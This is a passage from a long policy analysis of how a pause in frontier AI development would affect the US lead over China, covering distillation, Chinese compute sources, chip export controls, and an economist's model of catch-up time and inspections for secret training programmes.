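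Compulsory openness, as in Plan A, would show the follower how the leader's developers built a model, including which experiments failed. Distillation gives the follower only the model's answers, which show what it can do. The academics who imitated AlphaFold 2 when they knew only its outline took seven months and fell ten points short. With the full design, they would probably have been faster and come closer. If the United States alone had stopped, openness would also give Chinese laboratories a better starting point for going further.

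## Chips, stockpiles and export controls

A follower can also catch up by getting more chips, which most forms of pause would not prevent. How many chips China could add depends on where it gets its compute, because American export controls can restrict some sources more easily than others.

### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the number of operations per second that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform, so several weaker chips may count as one. In 2026 China had access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of an IFP study. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65 per cent of it coming from American-designed chips.

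These figures could be far off. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every chip that China might have made, bought, smuggled or rented, and got 2.8 million. A second article with the same title, by another ChinaTalk writer, estimated how much computing China's chatbots, businesses and surveillance systems need, and also got 2.8 million. The agreement offers only limited support for that total, because the second estimate assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any moment. The article gives a common range of 10 to 30 per cent, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

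The ratio of American to Chinese compute is just as hard to estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset and China 15 per cent, a ratio of only five to one. IFP's ratio of 16 to one is more recent and refers to compute for training AI.

Hindustan Times gives IFP's shares for rented and smuggled chips, which leave somewhat more than half for everything else.

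| Source | Share of China's compute | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | Nearly a quarter | American licences for foreign data centres |
| Smuggled | About a fifth | Enforcement and high prices |
| Chinese chips and legal imports | Somewhat over half | Chinese factories, memory, American licences and Beijing's own import limits |

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. IFP forecast that rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, an increase equal to 43 per cent of all the compute China was expected to add.

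The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for almost 300,000, and Epoch had to guess the rest. It assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible. A separate calculation, based on the number of black-market dealers and how much each sells, gave about 700,000.

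### The limits on Chinese chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and SMIC, a state-backed company, makes them. SMIC lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, which would be too few to meet demand.

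The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is much more generous, assuming that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage would fall even though Huawei doubled its output, because Nvidia is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

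Memory may be the tighter limit. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and China's main producer, CXMT, has begun making a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable. Chinese-made memory went into about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest needed stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

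China had time to build those stockpiles. The United States restricted memory sales in December 2024, but the plan had leaked in July, and Chinese companies bought enough memory to last a few years, according to Heim in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Huawei also used a front company to get about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from TSMC. Heim estimates that these are equivalent to about a million H100s. Both stocks are finite, so Huawei's growth will increasingly depend on SMIC and CXMT.

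China could become more self-sufficient in AI chips while getting fewer new ones, so reports that it is close to making all its own can mislead. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would make nearly 90 per cent of sales in 2026, with shipments up by 83 per cent. In 2025 Chinese customers received about 4 million AI chips, of which 2.36 million were American. If shipments of the other 1.64 million grew by 83 per cent and made up 90 per cent of the market, the total would fall to about 3.3 million, though each newer chip does more work.

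### If a pause leaves chip supply alone

Suppose the leader has 16 units of compute and the follower has one. Each year the leader adds 12 units and the follower adds 1.2. After three years of a pause that doesn't cover chips, the leader has 52 units and the follower has 4.6, so the ratio falls from 16 to 11.3. China's yearly additions would fall by roughly 45 per cent if it could no longer add rented or smuggled chips. If export controls cut the follower's additions by 45 per cent, to 0.66 units a year, the follower ends up with just under three units and the ratio rises from 16 to 17.4.

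Over time the ratio moves towards the ratio of the two countries' annual additions. With these numbers, it falls whenever the follower adds more than 0.75 units a year, a sixteenth of what the leader adds. The table shows other possibilities.

| Chip supply during a three-year pause | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country adds chips | 16 | 1 | 16.0 |
| Leader adds 12 a year, follower 1.2 | 52 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
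| Controls cut the follower to 0.66 a year | 52 | 2.98 | 17.4 |
| The same, and the follower loses the quarter of its stock that it rents | 52 | 2.73 | 19.0 |
| Relaxed controls double the follower's additions to 2.4 a year | 52 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Leader stops buying chips, follower adds 1.2 a year | 16 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The numbers are invented, and the follower's are a little high, since its stock more than doubles in the first year. IFP forecasts that China's compute will grow by 91 per cent by the end of 2027. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports an industry forecast of similar growth for 2026.

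In a long pause, the United States could lose most of its compute lead even if it sold China no chips. American companies buy chips partly because they expect to train better models. A long pause could remove that reason and make it harder to raise money for data centres, while the Chinese government could keep paying for Chinese ones.

The lead in months changes proportionally less than the compute ratio. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a ratio of 16 gives a lead of about 13 months, 11.3 gives just under 12, 6.3 gives about nine, and 3.5 gives six. Compute alone might sustain these leads some time after training resumed, if both countries had equally good methods.

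### When a stockpile helps

Extra chips do little for a permitted training run once the follower has enough to reach the ceiling. The second ChinaTalk article put China's dedicated training chips at about 128,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft assumes that 16 H100s take a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At that speed, China's chips would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. Large clusters lose some speed in practice, but another 100,000 chips would still add almost nothing to a permitted run. They could help run models for customers, or help with experiments if research stayed legal.

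If the ceiling is at the frontier and the follower is still below it, new chips directly help the follower catch up, but slowly unless its methods also improve. A follower that needed ten times its present compute would take seven and a half years to get it at 1.2 units a year, and almost 14 years at 0.66. The leader's purchases in the meantime don't affect this wait, because the follower is trying to match a model that the leader has already trained.

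Stockpiles matter much more for secret training. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors under Plan A to find all but 1.5 per cent of existing chips. For China in 2026, that would leave about 69,000 H100-equivalents hidden, more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for the country's entire training cluster. Smuggled chips would be the easiest to leave off a declaration, because no honest sales record shows them arriving in China. Epoch's range for smuggled chips spans 1.3 million, so American intelligence could not confidently say that a Chinese declaration was short by 69,000. Chinese negotiators would presumably notice that the same percentage of American chips is a far larger number.

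Stockpiles matter most when the pause ends and training resumes. Chips bought during the pause can then all be used for larger training runs, even if they had been running existing models for customers. Older chips lose value as better ones appear, so a government planning for a restart would gain more from chips bought late in the pause, or from the factories to make them, than from chips bought early.

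### Four years of controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main controls on 7 October 2022. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those critical for military advantage. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified chips that stayed within the limits. Heim attributes this to errors in the rule's specifications and says these chips made DeepSeek's rise possible.

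In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits and barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether the rule covered renting chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of American AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In December 2024 a further rule added high-bandwidth memory to the list (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

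The Biden administration tried to close the remaining gaps in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. But BIS warned at the time that supplying data centres that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

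Washington then changed course twice on what Nvidia could sell directly. It required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026 it also began to consider sales of the H200, provided exporters showed that American buyers would not face shortages and submitted the chips for independent testing in the United States. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* had opposed such sales because the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than anything China could make.

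Beijing discouraged purchases of both chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that American officials called the number of Nvidia processors shipped since the H200 decision "trivial". But Beijing made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Tom's Hardware). 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are mainly for games and design and fall just under the legal limits.

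### The rule on rented chips

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, extends export controls to rented computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant volumes of compute" to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already rent to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

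The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, because BIS thinks smugglers are likely to divert chips from those countries. And it makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's.

Chinese companies could still get around parts of the rule. Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video in an app, are exempt from the licence requirement. DayOne runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. It gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption generously, much of the compute that company uses at DayOne's sites could qualify. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United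 States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

Its legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing time fell outside export law, and had asked Congress to pass a bill covering it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered such sales. A data centre that lost its Chinese customers would have good arguments for a lawsuit.

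ChinaTalk models the effect as a delay in the compute that China can use for frontier training, which would not necessarily delay its AI abilities. For every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the delay would be a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay China by five to six months. The largest unknown is how strictly BIS will enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, but the Commerce Department has to apply it, and critics accuse Commerce of having stalled earlier action.

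Some effects appeared within weeks. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later, Hindustan Times reports. Alibaba's chief executive said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, and the company will increasingly train its Qwen models on its own chips. Tencent had also lost a deal with Oracle, reportedly to use 100,000 chips over five years. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle pulled out about two weeks before the rule, after American officials raised concerns.

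The large companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get priority for Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai built several of the models that came closest to the American frontier, but they are in more trouble because they make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. They may find short-term help, since middlemen could rent chips in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and a large number of H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong. It is too early to see any effect on the ability of new models.

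### Keep, relax or trade

During a pause, Washington could keep its export controls on chips, relax them, or offer to relax them if Beijing joins. The effect of each choice on the American lead depends on the form of the pause.

| Form of pause | If controls stay | If controls loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at the leader's present scale | Follower takes longer to reach the ceiling | Follower reaches it sooner |
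| Halt on research, or a low ceiling with a research ban | Ability gap holds, compute lead holds or grows | Ability gap holds, compute lead shrinks |
| Equal percentage cut in compute | Follower's allowance grows slowly | Follower's allowance grows faster |
| Delay in releasing models | Leader can pull further ahead in private | Follower trains larger models sooner |
| Only the leader stops | Follower overtakes later | Follower overtakes sooner |

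The row on percentage cuts assumes that the cut applies to whatever chips each country owns at the time. If the agreement instead fixed each country's allowance on the first day, new chips would not increase the computing power a country could use until the agreement ended.

Keeping the controls is best for the American lead in every row, provided that China would comply with the same agreement with or without them. The controls matter most when only the United States stops, since China's shortage of chips would then be one of the few things slowing it down. Under a low ceiling, they have the least effect on the ability gap because both countries already have more chips than they would be allowed to use in a training run.

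A pause would make it more tempting to relax the controls for nothing in return, because selling chips would seem harmless while nobody was allowed to train a larger model, and Nvidia would gain a great deal of revenue. But China would still own the chips when the pause ended. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have added about a quarter to IFP's total for China, measured by raw processing power.

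Trading chips for Chinese participation in a pause is harder to judge, because its value depends on what would happen without the trade. In the example at the start, the leader is six points ahead after a year if both countries stop and six points behind if it stops alone, a difference of 12 months' progress. In the chip example, doubling the follower's additions for three years cuts the lead that compute can sustain from about 12 months to nine. If Washington were going to pause anyway, it should accept losing three months of that lead in return for Chinese participation worth 12 months. But if it would otherwise not pause, it would be giving up chips for a pause that it might not need.

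China could also take the chips and then leave the agreement, and Washington could not get them back. Renting China access to chips would be safer for the United States, because an American-approved data centre abroad can cut off a customer the day an agreement collapses. Under the November rule, BIS will decide on licences case by case and has not listed the factors it will consider, so the government could grant licences while China complied and refuse them if it stopped. Plan A's proposal to put China's new data centres in Canada uses a similar idea.

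The United States has bargained with export controls before. A rule that took effect on 29 September 2025 extended BIS restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least 50 per cent owned by them. BIS suspended the rule for a year after trade talks with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A suspension that lapses on a fixed date gives each side a reason to keep its promises until then. But Beijing can also infer from the quick reversal that it may get controls lifted without giving up AI development.

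Offering finished chips may not win much from China. Washington has offered Beijing the H20 and the H200, and both times Beijing told its companies to hold back from buying them. Chinese companies are clearly keener on Nvidia's chips than their government is. Chipmaking machines and fast memory would probably interest Beijing more, since they would make China less dependent on American goodwill. Conceding them would also damage the American lead the most, because a factory keeps producing chips for years after an agreement fails.

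### Anthropic's claim of a 12 to 24-month lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the most ambitious claim for export controls. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a 12-to-24-month lead in frontier capabilities if they stopped smuggling, closed off foreign data centres, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and curbed distillation.

Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, governments have done all this, and China cannot match new American models until 2029 or 2030. American AI has spread around the world, and the United States has enough influence to get Beijing to negotiate on safety. In the second, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate models abroad that run on older chips, and China's government adopts AI faster than its rivals. Anthropic thinks this could make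 up for slightly weaker models.

Anthropic has a stake in the first version. It competes with Chinese laboratories for customers, says they copy its models, and needs chips that are in short supply. 80,000 Hours notes that a chip that doesn't go to China usually goes to an American buyer. The claim could still be right, but Anthropic's stake in it is a reason to check the numbers.

If distillation contributes nothing, the twelvefold calculation gives a rough estimate of the lead that each compute ratio would produce. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By this calculation, that would produce a lead of just under 12 months. IFP puts the present ratio at 16, which would produce a lead of 13 months. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) quotes an IFP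 researcher's estimate that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. A lasting ratio of 31 would produce a lead of about 17 months, and a 24-month lead would require a ratio of 144.

The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore believable if the defences against distillation work almost perfectly. The upper end needs more than chip controls, perhaps better methods. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to better methods, because more compute allows more experiments and AI models increasingly do research themselves. That could happen, though Barnett's study suggests that China already has enough chips to find most kinds of improvement. If the leader's advantage depends on its AI doing research, a pause that stopped such research would also stop the lead from growing.

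### Leaks, self-sufficiency and suspicion

Critics argue that the controls leak so badly that a government planning a pause shouldn't rely on them, and the record partly supports this view. Chinese companies found ways around the rules on chips, foreign factories and memory, and Heim judges the American response "too little, too late" in every case.

But two cases account for about nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of diversion cases. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. The list and the allegations are not proof, and large schemes may be easier to find. Still, a government that stopped a few big operators might stop much of the smuggling. When Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80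 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Controls also have value despite smuggling, because the ratio of 16 to one already includes the chips that got through.

The objection that export controls push China to build its own chip industry matters more for long pauses. The Business Times reports that Morgan Stanley expects China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42 per cent in 2025 to 70 per cent by the end of the decade. UBS expects nearly 90 per cent by 2028, according to Hindustan Times. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling to China would keep Chinese developers on American technology.

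Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls. China's reaction to the H200 supports this, because it pursued self-sufficiency even when American chips were on offer. Controls on chipmaking equipment also slow that effort, however controls on finished chips affect China's motives. This reply seems good enough for a pause of a year or two, since SMIC's plan to increase its advanced capacity fivefold is scheduled to take two years and CXMT still has to discard most of its best memory. The reply is much weaker for a pause lasting decades, as envisaged in the MIRI draft, because an agreement that froze AI research but not chipmaking would give China all the time it needed to build factories outside the control of American export licences.

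Controls also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a pause is not an attempt to hold China down. BIS says the new restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips. A Chinese negotiator who read that alongside a proposal to stop training could repeat the calculation above and find that the ratio would rise from 16 to 17.4 even if China complied.

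Anthropic believes that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large lead. This is plausible, because a government that expects to fall further behind has more reason to accept a freeze. But the controls only have this effect if the agreement offers China more than it would get by refusing. A joint limit on new chips would be one way to do that. If both countries stopped adding compute, the ratio would stay at 16, and Washington would not have to sell China anything. American companies would give up far more planned growth than Chinese ones, 12 units a year against 0.66 in the example. That sacrifice might make the offer credible to Beijing, but it might also keep Washington from ever making it.

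## How long the lead would last

A government can't work out how long its lead would last by adding up separate estimates for algorithms, copying and chips, because the gains overlap and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines these gains in one equation. He divides the follower's progress into its own research, which closes a fixed amount of the capability gap each month, and diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

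### If the leader stops completely

Suppose each country normally gains one point a month on some scale of ability, and the follower is seven points, or seven months, behind. Half of the follower's monthly gain comes from its own research and half from diffusion. Diffusion therefore closes a fourteenth of the gap each month.

If the leader stops, the gap at first shrinks by about a point a month. When it is down to 3.5 points, the follower's own research still closes half a point a month, but diffusion closes only a quarter of a point. Near the end, the gap shrinks at little more than half its initial rate, so the follower draws level after 9.7 months rather than the seven it would take at the initial rate.

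In symbols, a is the number of points that own research closes each month, d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and G is the gap. Once the leader has stopped, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + dG. If it was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is:

G = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

Setting G to zero gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time in months = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG₀ / a

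Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. In the example, u is 1 and d is 1/14, so the catch-up time is 14 × ln 2, or 9.7 months.

If diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is 4, and a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up. The table shows the gap in both cases.

| Months after the leader stops | Seven months behind, half from diffusion | Six months behind, 80% from diffusion |
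|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 4.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 9 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 12 | Follower ahead | Almost none |

In both cases the leader loses about 70 per cent of its lead in the first six months. An official who extended that trend in a straight line would expect the second follower to catch up in less than three more months, but it would need six.

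### Half of the progress and half of the lead

In Gan's 50 per cent case, half of the follower's current speed depends on the leader. The Institute for Progress' estimate that distillation recovers 6.5 months of a 13-month lead is also a half, but it measures how much further behind China would be without distillation.

A follower could, for example, have halved its lag from 13 months to 6.5 by copying the leader, and since kept pace entirely through its own research. Because its present progress would not depend on diffusion, it would catch up in 6.5 months if the leader stopped.

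The two approaches also differ on what happens if copying ends while the leader keeps going. In the institute's calculation, the lag grows to about 13 months and stays there, because the follower's compute and methods improve as fast as the leader's. In Gan's simple equation, a follower that loses half its speed falls half a point further behind every month, indefinitely.

The institute's figures allow a rough check on the catch-up times calculated above, 9.7 and 12 months. Assuming its compute and methods keep improving at their usual rate, the follower would catch up in about 7 months if distillation saved the same fraction of compute all the way to the leader's last model. It would need about 13 months if the saving had disappeared by the time it reached that model. Both calculated times lie in that range.

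### Where the twelve months comes from

Gan took the twelve-month assumption from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, but it doesn't show a calculation.

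Gan worked backwards from that estimate to the share of the follower's progress that diffusion has to supply. For a six-month lag to become twelve months of catch-up time, the share has to be 80 per cent. It would have to be 94 per cent with a four-month lag and 58 per cent with an eight-month lag. Nobody has measured this share directly. 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, but it counts American chips as part of that help, while Gan's model counts chips as part of the follower's own research.

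The chip figures suggest that 80 per cent is somewhat high. Gan also built a fuller version of the model, in which compute grows, better AI speeds up research, and a country has to quadruple its research compute to double its research speed. To match the assumed twelve months, the follower's own research must run at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which would require 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. But if American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, the Chinese have about 6 per cent of the American amount, and their research should run at a quarter of American speed.

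Gan tested a similar case, in which the follower's own research ran at 27 per cent of the leader's speed and diffusion supplied 61 per cent of the follower's progress. The catch-up time fell to 9.1 months. A lead of about nine months therefore fits the chip figures better than one of twelve, if both countries have equally good methods and devote the same share of their compute to research. Twelve months would be more plausible if Chinese methods were much worse without American help.

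Individual Chinese companies can be weaker than one would expect from the national figure. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But even a company with a twentieth of the leader's compute would do research at 22 per cent of the leader's speed.

The size of the lag is uncertain too. The table applies the simple formula to lags of five, seven and nine months, with different shares of diffusion. Seven months is Epoch AI's average. The table assumes that the follower was keeping pace when the leader stopped.

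| Lag when the leader stops | 25% from diffusion | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.8 months | 6.9 months | 10.1 months | 12.8 months |
| 7 months | 8.1 months | 9.7 months | 14.1 months | 17.9 months |
| 9 months | 10.4 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months | 23.0 months |

The leader would keep its lead through a six-month halt in all but one of these cases, and in that one it would lose the lead only in the last week. It would lose the lead during a two-year halt in all of them. Whether it would keep the lead through a one-year halt depends on which estimates are right.

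Real diffusion would probably slow more sharply near the end than the equation assumes, but the equation also leaves out research help from the leader's last model, which would speed it up. A follower that had been gaining on the leader before the halt, as Chinese laboratories were in the first half of 2026, would also catch up sooner than the table shows.

### If the leader only slows down

A leader that keeps moving gives the follower more to learn from, but it is also harder to catch. If the leader gains v points a month, the gap moves towards (v − a) / d, where a is the follower's monthly gain from its own research and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower eventually overtakes only if v is smaller than a. Diffusion doesn't affect this condition because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to learn from the leader.

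In the example where half the follower's progress comes from diffusion, its own research gains half a point a month, so it would never overtake a leader that slowed to half speed. The gap would still shrink, to three points after one year and 1.3 after two. If the leader had to stop completely after the first year, the follower would catch up in five months, compared with 9.7 months if the leader had stopped at the start. If the leader slowed to a quarter of its normal speed, the follower would overtake it in about 15 months.

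If 80 per cent of the follower's progress came from diffusion, a leader moving at half speed would keep a gap of at least 2.25 points, and the follower would also slow to half speed. The leader could drop to a tenth of its normal speed and still stay ahead for more than 16 months.

These results support ChinaTalk's conclusion that a slowdown of this kind would probably erase only part of the American lead. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. Under the square-root rule in Gan's fuller model, halving the leader's research compute would slow its research by only 29 per cent. In the half-diffusion example, the leader could give up three-quarters of its research compute before its research slowed to the pace of the follower's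 own research.

In the fuller model, the leader can slow down even more. At full speed, it spends half its compute on research into more capable AI. Gan calculates that it could cut this share to about 0.9 per cent and still keep its lead. If the leader cut it to 0.5 per cent, the follower would overtake after about 20 months. But the 0.9 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the follower's research is very slow. If that research ran at a quarter of the leader's speed, as the chip ratio implies, the minimum would be about 3 per cent.

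A proposal from the AI Futures Project comes fairly close to that limit. It would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. In Gan's simulation, the leader stays ahead under such a rule, but at the narrowest point the follower would need only 4.5 months to catch up if the leader halted.

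ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold roughly steady, and perhaps widen, if laboratories only delayed their releases. Gan doesn't model this, but the equation can be adapted by letting diffusion depend on the leader's best public model. Suppose diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, and American laboratories start holding back every new model for an extra six months. They release nothing for the first six months, and the follower narrows the public gap from six points to less than two. Meanwhile the leader keeps making progress in private, so the true gap grows to almost eight points. After releases resume, the public gap gradually returns to six and the true gap approaches twelve.

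ChinaTalk's more cautious forecast is still the better one, because theft, hiring and news of promising techniques don't have to wait for a release.

A leader that pauses alone can also resume development. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In the half-diffusion example, the leader restarts after a six-month halt with a lead of 2.1 points. The follower has little left to copy, so at first it advances by about 0.65 points a month while the leader gains a full point. By the equation, the leader regains half of its lost lead in just under ten months, and the gap eventually returns to seven points. This assumes that the leader can return to full speed immediately and that its staff and investors have not left during the pause.

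### If both countries stop

If both countries comply with a complete stop, the gap in ability stays the same. But if they keep adding chips during the pause, a country could move faster the later it decided to cheat. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that started a secret programme after a year would face the same gap as on the first day, but its research would be twice as fast.

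The table shows how many months a secret follower in the fuller model would need to reach the leader's frozen level. The columns differ in how much of the follower's progress came from diffusion before the pause.

| When the secret programme starts | 81% from diffusion | 61% from diffusion | None from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the pause | 12.0 months | 9.1 months | 6.0 months |
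| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.9 months | 3.3 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 3.6 months | 1.7 months |

In this model, extra chips shorten the catch-up time less for a follower that depends on diffusion from the leader, because they speed up only the follower's own research. A follower that never depended on the leader benefits fully from every new chip and does not slow down as it catches up.

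Analysts expect China's total compute to grow by around 90 per cent in a year, so the assumption that it doubles every six months is probably too pessimistic. If it doubled once a year, the simple formula would give about eight months for a secret follower after a two-year pause, compared with about five at Gan's rate. A limit on new chips would stop the part of the decline caused by growth in compute.

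Better training methods could shorten the time further. In Gan's model, a secret programme's own research speeds up only because compute grows and AI gets better at research. If scientists elsewhere kept finding more efficient methods during the pause, perhaps through permitted work on other applications, the programme could use those too. This is another reason for a long pause to cover research as well as training.

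### Finding a secret programme in time

To keep its lead, the leader has to discover the secret programme, decide what to do and restart its own development before the follower catches up. Gan writes the condition as:

detection time + restart time < catch-up time

If the pause is due to end sooner than that, the time remaining replaces the left side, because the leader will restart anyway.

An inspection system that is fast enough when a pause begins may be too slow later. Suppose inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme and the leader can restart immediately. That is fast enough on the first day, when the follower needs twelve months to catch up, but not a year later, when the follower needs only 8.6. If the leader takes two months to restart, inspectors have about six and a half months to find the programme after one year of the pause, and less than four after two years. An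 agreement could deal with this by requiring faster detection each year or by ending the pause earlier.

If the leader resumes research while it is still ahead, it keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. The leader easily meets this condition in Gan's fuller model, because its research is much faster than the follower's at the same level of ability.

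Gan also asks when inspections would deter a government from cheating. In an invented example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and getting caught leads to an open race worth 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. That threshold is surprisingly low, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

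As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep the same 32 per cent chance. In the example, their chance of finding a programme in any given month must be about twice as high after two years as on the first day. This makes inspections more expensive, and after 18.9 months they cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. At half the cost, the agreement could last until month 31.8, while at double the cost it could never begin. If both countries also committed to equal amounts of safety research and inspectors verified this, cooperation would be worth more and the agreement could last until month 25.5.

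The paper's tests show that these dates depend heavily on the values placed on survival and on strategic control. Gan says no evidence guides those values, so the dates are not forecasts. The example assumes fairly mild risks from AI. Under the wider scenario's risks, an all-out race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating early in the pause would then prefer to keep waiting, because restarting would be so dangerous. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

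A government's willingness to restart AI development matters as much as its inspectors. If Beijing believed that Washington would discover a secret programme and do nothing, better detection would do little to protect the American lead.

### Losing the lead and still finishing first

In Gan's fuller model, the leader can lose its lead and still reach the final milestone first, which is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose both countries agree to a 36-month pause, the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader waits the full term. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year. It then has nobody to learn from, and its research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be.

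By the time the leader restarts, its compute has doubled six times and its research is eight times as fast. It then makes the progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause in 3.6 months, and reaches the final milestone at month 39.6. By the same equations, the follower would have reached that milestone on its own at about month 48.

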